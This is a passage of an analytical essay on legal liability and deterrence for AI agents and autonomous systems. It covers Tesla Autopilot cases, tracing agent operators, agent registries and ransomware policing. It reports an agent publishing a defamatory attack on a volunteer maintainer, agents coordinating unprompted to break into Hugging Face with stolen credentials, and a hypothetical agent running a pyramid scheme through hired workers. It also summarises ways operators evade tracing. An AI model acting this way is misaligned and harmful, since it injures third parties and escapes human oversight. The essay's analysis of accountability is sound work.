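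A 2026 Texas case shows why it matters whether the person or the software was driving. On June 19, Michael Butler's Tesla crashed into a house in Katy at up to 73 mph and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. Butler told police that Full Self-Driving was on and that he had passed out after changing the music, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If so, the software did not cause the crash, and Butler's case is closer to an ordinary prosecution for dangerous driving.

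Victims have had more success than prosecutors in holding the company responsible. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla on Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while feeling for a phone he had dropped. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

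The civil case examined Tesla's own decisions, which the prosecutions of drivers had not done. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that anyone at Tesla had a guilty mind, and the jury could divide the blame, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. Jurors also heard public statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, so the company had apparently expected to do much better in court. Dozens of similar cases are pending.

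With punitive damages, the total is about 5.7 times the compensation. Under Bentham's formula, that multiple is right if a company pays for about one in six of the harms it is responsible for (1/5.7 ≈ 0.18). Nobody knows the real proportion, but some multiple makes sense when many victims settle for little or never sue.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is reasonable for mature products, where the standard reflects long experience, but less persuasive for a new technology, because the first few companies to sell it largely set the standard themselves.

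The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But Tesla's 33 percent share of the blame measures how much it contributed to one crash, not how badly it behaved. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous design to every customer might deserve punishment even if each driver who crashed was mostly to blame. The foundation also denies that Tesla acted reprehensibly, and the award depends much more on that question.

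Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is suing OpenAI, has also taken Tesla's side, with the support of Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That position is in tension with his case against OpenAI, though the two raise different legal questions. His proposed limit would still leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The prospect of losing a case of that size would give the company with 40 test cars more than enough reason to put a second person in every car.

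## Agents whose operators cannot be found

When a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, police knew whose car it was, but an AI agent that does harm over the internet may leave its victim with only a username. In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Nobody admitted to running it for six days, and the person who then came forward did so anonymously.

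### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. On GitHub, where the project's volunteers share code, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that might have made the library slightly faster. Willison (2026) thought the change was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

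The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then looked up information about Shambaugh and wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It linked to the post under the rejected code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* gives the date as February 11. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read only the agent's version.

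*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts by Shambaugh, includes the operator's account of the agent's instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that gives an AI model a memory and a schedule and lets it use a computer. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and set itself reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me".

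OpenClaw agents also have a "soul" document, an text file describing their character that they can edit themselves. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they responded to the criticism afterwards only by telling the agent to "act more professional".

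Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, because it had worked day and night for 59 hours, published the attack eight hours in, and written long posts faster than a person could have. He estimated a 20 percent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for these other possibilities was that the operator was anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time during those hours, and may have invented the soul document. These are the estimates of one man, who was also the victim, but his evidence on both sides is specific and the estimates seem fair.

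A prosecutor would have had little basis for charges even if the operator had given a name. Defamation in the United States is mostly handled in civil courts, where a private person who sues usually has to show that the defendant was at least careless. Telling an agent to answer its critics without first asking its operator could well count as careless.

Shambaugh, who had only public information, called the agent untraceable. GitHub had the account's records. The operator claimed to have switched between models from several providers so that no one company had a full picture of what the agent was doing, but each provider may still have had a customer's name. Nobody is known to have asked a court to order any of these companies to identify the operator. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The case shows that a victim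 acting alone could not find the operator. The police might have, if the agent had done something serious enough for them to investigate.

### From an act to a person

Investigators usually start where the harm happened and work backwards. The affected website's records give them an account and the network address it connected from. The address may lead to a company that rents out computers, whose billing records may lead to a bank customer. The company that supplies the AI model may also have a record of what that customer told the agent to do. Each step normally requires a legal order, which can take months longer to enforce if the company is in another country.

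| Link | What it can show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the website | An email address and login times | The details are false, or the account belongs to someone else |
| Payment | A customer whose identity a bank has checked | The service was free, or the money did not pass through a bank |
| Hosting company | Who rented the computer | The agent runs on a private machine |
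| Model provider | The customer and the instructions | The model is open-weight, so there is no provider to ask |
| The agent's own files | What the operator wanted | The operator has deleted or rewritten them |

The first four links can identify a person. The best evidence of a guilty mind is the agent's instructions, which may be recovered from the provider or the agent's own files. Without them, an investigator who has found the operator may still be unable to prove a crime.

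An operator who makes no effort to hide is fairly easy to find, because one good record is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a website, a payment company, a hosting company and a model provider each have an independent 50 percent chance of being able to name the operator. The chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent. If the operator runs an open-weight model at home, only the website might be able to identify them, and the chance falls to 50 percent. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because someone who gives one company a false name will probably give it to all four. Deliberate criminals are therefore much harder to find than careless hobbyists.

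The developer of an open-weight model also has no means of stopping an agent that runs on a downloaded copy. A company that runs its own model can close a customer's account, read the logs and improve the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies. Shambaugh found that chatbots from the major AI companies often refused to discuss his case, perhaps because of their safety filters. He pointed out that these refusals have no effect on models running on personal computers.

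Open-weight developers themselves are easy to find but, like FedEx, hard to blame, because they offer everyone the same thing.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can still leave traces. The largest of these models need more computing power than most people own, so many operators have to rent it from a hosting company, whose records may help identify them. The agent can also harm strangers only through a website, an email service or a payment system, and the owner of that service can keep records and block the agent.

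Tracing an action back to an operator takes more steps when agents give work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent splits up a user's request and passes the parts to specialised agents, often built by other companies. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, an account of a workshop on agents and the internet, warns that login and logging systems assume an identifiable human behind each action.

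*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case set in 2030, in which a man accepts an app's offer to speed up his home internet. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a group of small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the man's network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

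Most people in such a case would have done nothing malicious. But they know they might be liable, so they would all prefer their agents to be hard to trace, as Arbel and colleagues observe. This is a problem for any plan to hold users accountable for what their agents do. In Becker's terms, a higher penalty (f) gives people a reason to hide, and if many do, the probability of punishment (p) falls.

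### The hired hands

An agent can also lengthen the trail back to its operator by hiring people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which pays early members with later members' money. It advertises small jobs on a freelancing website, and the people it hires register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the user comes back horrified.

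The user wanted money but did not intend a crime. The developer did not know about the scheme. Each hired worker did a job that is lawful in itself, and English law calls the workers innocent agents if none of them knew what the job was for. The AI agent planned the whole scheme, but the law treats it as software, which cannot have a guilty mind.

The law on innocent agents is old and normally works well. It assigns responsibility for a crime to the person who planned it, not to someone who carried it out unknowingly. In the sixteenth-century English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court held the husband guilty of murdering the child. In the pyramid scheme, the planner is a piece of software, so the same rule assigns responsibility to the software.

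Krook considers five scenarios with four parties each and finds clear liability in only one of the twenty combinations, when a user sets out to commit a crime. In ten more, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected. The other nine produce no liability, but this count overstates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which would not be convicted in any case. Krook also counts an anonymous user as not liable, though someone who orders a crime under a false name is guilty even if they haven't been caught.

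The user in the pyramid scheme may also be liable. Someone who gives an agent a credit card and an open-ended order to make money, then ignores it for weeks, could face a civil suit and perhaps a charge based on recklessness. The workers could be liable for deliberate ignorance if they were paid suspiciously well and avoided asking why. Krook suspects that when no user can be found, the police will be tempted to go after the workers because they are the only people who can be identified. That would be another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, and less excusable than the one in Tempe, because the driver there could brake, while a hired driver who has never seen the plan has no way to stop it.

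Agents can already hire people, but this is still a long way from organised crime. A website called RentAHuman lets agents advertise physical tasks, and in February 2026 an agent offered to pay someone to bring a Pepsi to its user at the door of a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam.

Evidence from the same month suggests that agents lacked the initiative at the time. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude. The agents rarely pursued goals on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. They needed a lot of help to set up email accounts. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing them.

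MJ Rathbun ran on the same software that month and worked for 59 hours. Its instructions may explain the difference, since its operator had told it to schedule its own work and stop asking questions. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that OpenClaw agents acted independently only when somebody told them explicitly how.

Tracing an operator may not settle who is to blame. In the study, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people impersonating the owner. An operator traced by the police could therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that somebody else had given the order.

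The study is also old for this field. Five months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. Those agents were much more capable than the ones in the study, and OpenAI had told them to hack something, though not Hugging Face. But nobody had told them to work together, so a lack of initiative no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

The least plausible part of the scenario is that an agent would hide the plan from its workers by accident. An agent that commits a crime by being too helpful has no particular reason to divide the work so that nobody recognises the crime. Whoever does that is trying to avoid detection, and will usually be a human criminal who has a guilty mind but is hard to find. The exception would be an agent that expects somebody to check its work and wants to pass, like those that attacked Hugging Face. No agent is known to have hired people for a crime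 that its user did not want. Criminals who use agents to hire unwitting helpers seem the more immediate danger.

### Tornado Cash: software nobody could switch off

Courts have already dealt with Tornado Cash, a program that its own developers could not stop. It pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match deposits with withdrawals. It consists mainly of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by thousands of computers. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the central contracts, and after that nobody could alter them or turn them off.

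In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making the program illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered billions of dollars through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

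Prosecutors had more success charging one of the developers, Roman Storm. They argued that he and his partners had profited from the service, had run the website through which most people used it, and could have put checks on that website. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the undecided charges.

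An open-weight model resembles the central contracts, because its developer cannot recall it. But the case against Storm relied heavily on what he and his partners had kept running, and a developer who only publishes a model has no such ongoing operation. Prosecutors are unlikely to extend the precedent to that developer, given Galeotti's remark, two weeks after the verdict, about writing code without ill intent.

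Agents are easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one respect. Thousands of computers run Tornado Cash's contracts, so shutting down one computer does not stop them. An agent runs on particular machines, which the police can seize or a hosting company can switch off if someone finds them before the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

### Number plates for agents

Lawmakers could require agents to carry a name, if the lack of one is what hides their operators. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for using agents securely. Organisations would keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents and logs that nobody can secretly alter.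 Gottheimer said the bill would help companies know "exactly who's behind" the agents.

The bill would most help organisations that already want to behave well. A company with good logs could work out which of its agents had done what, and its staff would find it harder to lose or rewrite the evidence. OpenAI might have noticed its agents' message board sooner. The bill would press companies seeking new federal contracts to meet the standards, but for most organisations the standards would be voluntary. The bill would have given the person who ran MJ Rathbun no reason to follow them.

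Another proposal, Senate bill S. 5051, is closer to a registration system. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, its registration and what its user has authorised it to do. Companies certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) offer the most detailed design, drawing on a workshop held after the Hugging Face attack. The operator registers an agent with an independent registry, which issues a code. Like a car's number plate, the code means nothing to a passer-by, but the registry can connect it to a legally responsible person. Depending on the risk, websites could ignore the code, check that it exists or require more information. An agent might be able to read a web page without identification but need it to open a bank account.

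Under that system, GitHub could have required a code from MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the registry to name the operator. The second of the six conditions would then be met for operators who are careless rather than criminal, and there may be a great many of them. They might also take more care, if Nagin is right that the certainty of being caught deters people.

A registry that can trace every agent poses a considerable privacy risk, because it can also reveal what an agent's user reads, buys and asks about. Hadfield and colleagues would limit the data collected, leave sensitive parts with a neutral third party and release them only through legal process after an agent has caused harm. These protections are sensible, but hackers and governments would still want the data.

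Registration would also burden people who don't use agents. An agent without a code can pretend to be human, and MJ Rathbun's account looked much like anyone else's apart from some crustacean emoji. A website that wants to exclude unregistered agents therefore has to make its human visitors prove that they are human. This would add little burden for banks, which already check their customers, but it could end anonymous posting on discussion forums. That seems a lot to give up to catch the author of a rude blog post.

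Criminals have good reason to avoid a registry, and they can do so by running unregistered agents or stealing someone else's registration code, as bank robbers steal number plates. A registry also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using stolen credentials at Hugging Face. Suppose operators register 95 of every 100 agents, and each unregistered agent is ten times as likely to commit a crime as a registered one. The unregistered 5 percent would then account for 50 of every 145 crimes, or about a third.

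Registration can still work if enough services turn away unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. They propose that agents act through a new kind of company owned by identifiable humans, with a digital certificate for each action. This would be enforced by restricting access to things that are hard to do without, such as computing power and American markets. Criminals do get around the banking rules, but at some expense and risk. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of banks may turn to cryptocurrency, which anyone can use without identification. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use it unless a human explicitly approves. That could restrain the agents of large companies, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could retrain it to use cryptocurrency without approval.

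## Ransomware: known crimes, few arrests

A registry would help police identify an agent's operator, but in ransomware cases police often know who the suspect is and still can't make an arrest. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, usually in cryptocurrency. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. This is plainly extortion, and it is deliberate, so prosecutors don't have the trouble showing intent that they would have with a break-in nobody wanted, like the one at Hugging Face. Ransomware is therefore a fairly good measure of how much crime goes unpunished when the law is clear.

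### A crime with several trades

Developers write the ransomware and run the servers behind it. Affiliates, who are more like franchisees than employees, use it to attack victims and demand ransoms. LockBit, once the largest ransomware gang, kept 20 percent of each affiliate's ransoms, according to the security company Trend Micro. A smaller gang called Nefilim took the same share.

Affiliates can also buy access to a victim's network from an "initial access broker", who sells stolen logins and other ways in. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) cites an estimate that the average price of such access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. Other groups launder the proceeds. *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*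 (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Chinese-language networks alone laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency from all kinds of crime in 2025.

Most of these suppliers have many customers and competitors, so a gang that loses one supplier can find another. Police got unusually far with Nefilim. In September 2026 a Zurich court sentenced a Ukrainian living in Switzerland to 12 years and nine months for developing Nefilim and two other kinds of ransomware (Cluley, *Ukrainian ransomware developer jailed for nearly 13 years*). In October a US court sentenced Artem Stryzhak, a Nefilim affiliate, to 70 months. But Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, whom prosecutors accuse of being an administrator of the gang, has evaded capture (Greig, 2026, *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*). Stryzhak had left Nefilim in 2021 for a rival gang, Hive, which attacked hospitals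 during the pandemic. If police had arrested only Nefilim's developer that year, Stryzhak could have carried on with Hive's software.

### Three arrests per thousand

The best-known estimate is that about 3 in 1,000 computer crimes lead to an arrest. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for Third Way, a Washington think tank. They counted 581 arrests for hacking by state and local police in 2016 and 251 for cybercrime by the Secret Service. The FBI no longer published a separate number, so they assumed it had made between 49 and 105 arrests, as in the two previous years. The paper gives the total as 871 to 927, which is ten less than these figures add up to, but this makes no practical difference. They divided the total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received that year and got 0.31 percent.

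Many victims never report the crime. Eoyang and colleagues assumed that one in six does, which lowers the arrest rate to about 0.05 percent, or one arrest for every 2,000 crimes.

The estimate is rough. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but the complaints covered every kind of internet crime, including sellers who took payment and sent nothing. By the paper's count, at most 193,700 of the complaints concerned serious attempts to breach a person's or an organisation's security. Counting only those complaints raises the rate to almost 0.5 percent. The arrests are also undercounted, because only 6,849 state and local agencies supplied figures. However, not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed from IC3 complaints. Even if the real rate were several times the estimate, it would be far below the 18 percent of property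 crimes and 46 percent of violent crimes that police cleared that year, normally by arresting and charging somebody.

Nobody seems to have published a better national figure since. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in 2025 that national crime statistics still covered cybercrime poorly, although two 2022 laws required the FBI to add it. Complaints have grown much faster than anyone could expect arrests to grow. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, up 26 percent from the year before. To match the 2016 arrest rate, police would have had to make about 3,100 arrests.

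With p = 0.003, Bentham's formula gives the following fine for an offence that does $10,000 of harm:

f = h/p = $10,000 / 0.003 ≈ $3.3 million.

| Chance of punishment | Where it comes from | Fine for $10,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Property crimes cleared, 2016 | $56,000 |
| 0.3% | Computer-crime arrests per complaint, 2016 | $3.3 million |
| 0.05% | The same, allowing for unreported crime | $20 million |

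Ransomware criminals attack many victims, so each criminal's risk of arrest is greater than 3 in 1,000. If every offender committed 100 offences, three arrests per 1,000 offences would mean three arrests for every ten offenders, or a 30 percent chance of arrest for each. Each offender would also have done $1 million of harm, so the fine would still be $1 million / 0.3, or $3.3 million.

Few criminals could pay that, so the remaining penalty is prison. Stryzhak's 70 months, multiplied by 0.003, comes to an average of about six days per attack. The median ransom in 2025 was $59,556, according to Chainalysis, and an affiliate who keeps 80 percent gets about $47,600. Only about 28 percent of victims paid, so an attack was worth very roughly $13,000 to the affiliate. A lot of people would risk an average of six days in prison for $13,000, and doubling every sentence would raise that average to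 only about twelve days.

### The operation against LockBit

LockBit appeared around the start of 2020 and was behind about a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023, according to the UK government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States* reports more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and at least $500 million in ransoms paid. Lost business and repairs cost the victims billions more.

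Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) secretly got into LockBit's network, working with the FBI and police from nine other countries. On February 20, 2024, it announced that it had taken control of the system affiliates used to build their attacks and the website where LockBit published stolen files. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* lists the other gains: LockBit's source code, its tool for copying victims' data, 28 servers belonging to affiliates, and more than 1,000 keys that could unlock victims' files. Dissent's *Updating* (2024) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, put the number of servers at 34. The authorities also froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. For the rest of the week, the NCA used LockBit's own website to publish what it had learned about the gang.

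Police arrested two people that morning, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Two affiliates, Mikhail Vasiliev and Ruslan Astamirov, were already in custody, and both pleaded guilty in July 2024. Vasiliev had attacked at least 12 victims before Canadian police arrested him in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

In August, Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, whom US prosecutors accuse of being a LockBit developer. He received about $10,000 a month in cryptocurrency and admitted to the Israelis that he had written code for the gang, including a program that printed the ransom note on every printer in a victim's network. Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* describes four more arrests: a suspected developer wanted by France, two people in Britain who had allegedly helped an affiliate, and an administrator of a bulletproof hosting company in Spain.

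The police had also identified the man they say ran LockBit. He went by LockBitSupp online and had been so sure of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could find out his name. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The United States then offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, 40 times what Microsoft had offered for Conficker's creators.

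By March 2025 federal prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven members of LockBit and had three of them in custody: Vasiliev, Astamirov and Panev. The other four, Khoroshev, Mikhail Matveev, Artur Sungatov and Ivan Kondratyev, are Russians who remained at large, presumably in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The first, second and fourth of the six conditions hold for these four men, but no American court can reach them.

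These announcements add up to about nine arrests for more than 2,500 victims, or about 3.6 arrests per 1,000 victims, which is close to Third Way's estimate for computer crime overall. The comparison is crude, but police in a dozen countries had worked on LockBit for years, and most gangs get far less attention.

### How safe a safe haven is

A country that won't extradite its criminals still does not protect them completely. Russia itself has charged Matveev with computer crimes, CyberScoop reported. Suspects who leave the country can also lose that protection. Panev was in Israel, Stryzhak was living in Barcelona, and the developer of Nefilim had settled near Basel. In September 2026, a US court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian lawyer who had built malware for the gang Conti, to four years (Paganini, 2026, *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence*).

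In practice, Khoroshev's penalty is that he can't safely travel or easily use a Western bank. That would be hard for some people to bear, but perhaps not for a man with millions in ransoms who likes living in Russia, and younger criminals there can see that he is still free. Prosecutors tend to say they will find every member of the conspiracy and bring them to justice, as the US attorney in New Jersey did when Panev arrived. They found the four men, but they can't bring them to justice unless the men travel or Russia changes its policy.

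### Did the attacks stop?

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit's active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent. The agency was judging its own work after less than three months, but Trend Micro also found that the operation against LockBit had done significant damage, despite LockBit's claims to the contrary. It found that LockBit's new website exaggerated the gang's activity by listing old victims and other gangs' victims.

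The gang still came back. Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* reports about a dozen victims in September 2025, half of them hit by a new version called LockBit 5.0. LockBit was the seventh most common kind of ransomware in victims' reports to the FBI in 2025. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* reports that by November 16, 2026, the gang had claimed 399 victims on the new version's website, 15 of them in the previous 30 days. If the claims are true, the new version has averaged fewer than 30 victims a month since its release. The gang still runs a real business, but a much smaller one than when it accounted for a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks.

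Other gangs took LockBit's place. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* describes how RansomHub and then Qilin tried to recruit LockBit's affiliates. A newer gang, The Gentlemen, had no victims in August 2025 and 166 in the first quarter of 2026, which made it the third largest in the world (Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*).

Ransomware overall has therefore become more common but less profitable since the operation. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency for companies and governments, estimates the ransoms paid each year. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* report some of its earlier figures.

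| Year | Ransoms paid worldwide | Share of victims who paid | Ransomware complaints to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72% | 2,825 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% | 3,156 |
| 2025 | $820 million | 29% | 3,611 |

The figure for 2025 will probably rise to about $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments, so the decline may have stopped. The sudden drop in the share of victims who paid may also be overstated. Gangs claimed 50 percent more victims in 2025, but some relisted old victims or copied other gangs' victims, which makes it look as if more victims refused to pay. Even so, Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that it sees fewer of them paying. Arete attributes much of this change to better backups and security software, so police work doesn't account for all of it.

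Harm from ransomware can stay high even when ransom payments fall. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production lines in several countries and caused about $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times what victims worldwide paid in ransoms that year. The FBI's figure for ransomware losses in 2025, $32 million, is far too low because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims don't report an amount. The residual harm from ransomware is therefore large, but its exact size is unknown.

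### Disruption without arrests

The police operation against LockBit achieved more through seizures than through arrests. Police eventually had over 2,500 decryption keys, which help victims whether or not anyone goes to prison. In Becker's model, seizures reduce the gain from an offence, while arrests raise the expected punishment. Reducing the gain is often the only option left when most of the offenders live where they can't be brought to trial.

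Most affiliates also probably gained less than they had hoped. LockBit's records showed that up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. The records also showed that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen files after victims paid, and that some of the keys it sold them didn't work. Publishing this gave affiliates a reason to stay away. It also gave victims a reason not to pay, which threatening affiliates with prison would not have done.

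Sanctions also put pressure on victims. An American company that pays LockBit risks breaking the sanctions against Khoroshev, and Arete expects this to hold back the gang's recovery. Threatening victims with a penalty because the criminal is out of reach is an uncomfortable way to fight crime, and a hospital whose records are locked may have no good alternative to paying. But every ransom helps finance the next attack, so there is a reasonable case for making payment difficult, at least where the victim can recover without it.

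Fraud investigators have had more success in getting money back because they can stop it on the way. When a victim quickly reports a fraudulent transfer, IC3 staff ask the receiving bank to freeze the funds, which they can do without knowing who the thief is. In 2025 they did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take, or 58 percent. This works mostly for bank transfers, since cryptocurrency can move without passing through a bank. The frozen money equaled less than 4 percent of the $17.7 billion that victims reported losing to online fraud.

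Governments have also targeted the suppliers that gangs share. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several bulletproof hosting companies, including Zservers, which had served LockBit. That May, police in Europe and North America seized servers behind programs that several gangs used to get into victims' computers. Chainalysis argues that such suppliers are better targets than individual gangs because many criminals depend on them. The reasoning is sound, though the company has an interest in the conclusion because it sells the tracing that this strategy needs. Chainalysis also found that large payments to access brokers tend to come about 30 days before a rise in ransoms and victims, which could give defenders some warning.

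The main objection to disruption is that criminals rebuild. US authorities took over Hive's servers in early 2023. Researchers cited by the security company WatchGuard say the authorities made no arrests at the time and the gang returned as Hunters International. Chainalysis concedes that disruption has not drastically reduced the number of attacks. Police who rely on disruption have to keep doing it.

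Arrests and disruption also reinforce each other. Police found source code and logins for LockBit's control panel on Panev's computer, and prosecutors traced his pay through cryptocurrency records. Without the threat of arrest, a gang's administrators could rebuild at little personal risk each time they lost their servers. The NCA's operation supports using both methods, though it gives little reason to expect prosecutions to achieve more than disruption does.

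### Extortion with an AI model

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The campaign hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 (The Japan Times, 2025). Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of skilled criminals, and that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end" (OODA Loop, *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*).

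The same report describes a second business, in which someone sold ransomware that an AI model had written, without having to program it themselves. Chainalysis reports that some gangs experimented with using AI to negotiate with victims in mid-2025, and cites AI-assisted tools as one reason access to victims' networks has become so cheap.

Existing law covers all 17 attacks, because the person behind them meant to extort money. But Anthropic did not name the hacker, and no charges over the campaign seem to be public. If three offences in 1,000 lead to an arrest, a hacker with 17 victims has about a 5 percent chance of being arrested.

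AI could lower that risk by removing the need to divide the work among several people. The police reached LockBit through things its members had to share, such as servers, a control panel, messages and payments to one another. A criminal who gets the same work from an agent has fewer partners to pay, quarrel with or be betrayed by.

The criminal does depend on the company that runs the model. Anthropic found this campaign itself and could see what its customer had asked for. Police had to hack LockBit to get that kind of evidence. AI companies are therefore well placed to disrupt these crimes, as long as criminals don't switch to open-weight models. The companies' reports cover only the cases they caught, so they don't show how many were missed.

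The FBI has begun to publish figures on crimes that involve AI. In 2025, victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. These figures depend on what victims noticed, and a ransomware victim sees the same ransom note whether an agent or a person locked the files.

If a rogue agent took up extortion on its own, police would have nobody to arrest for it unless its operator or developer had committed some other offence. They could still use much of what worked against LockBit, because they can seize a server, freeze an account and hand out decryption keys without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. Exposing Khoroshev hurt LockBit because affiliates and victims had to trust him, and sanctions hurt because he wanted to travel and spend his money. Travel restrictions would not affect an agent, so police would have to depend much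 more on finding its machines and money quickly.

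## Prohibition, speeding and card fraud: crimes that societies tolerated

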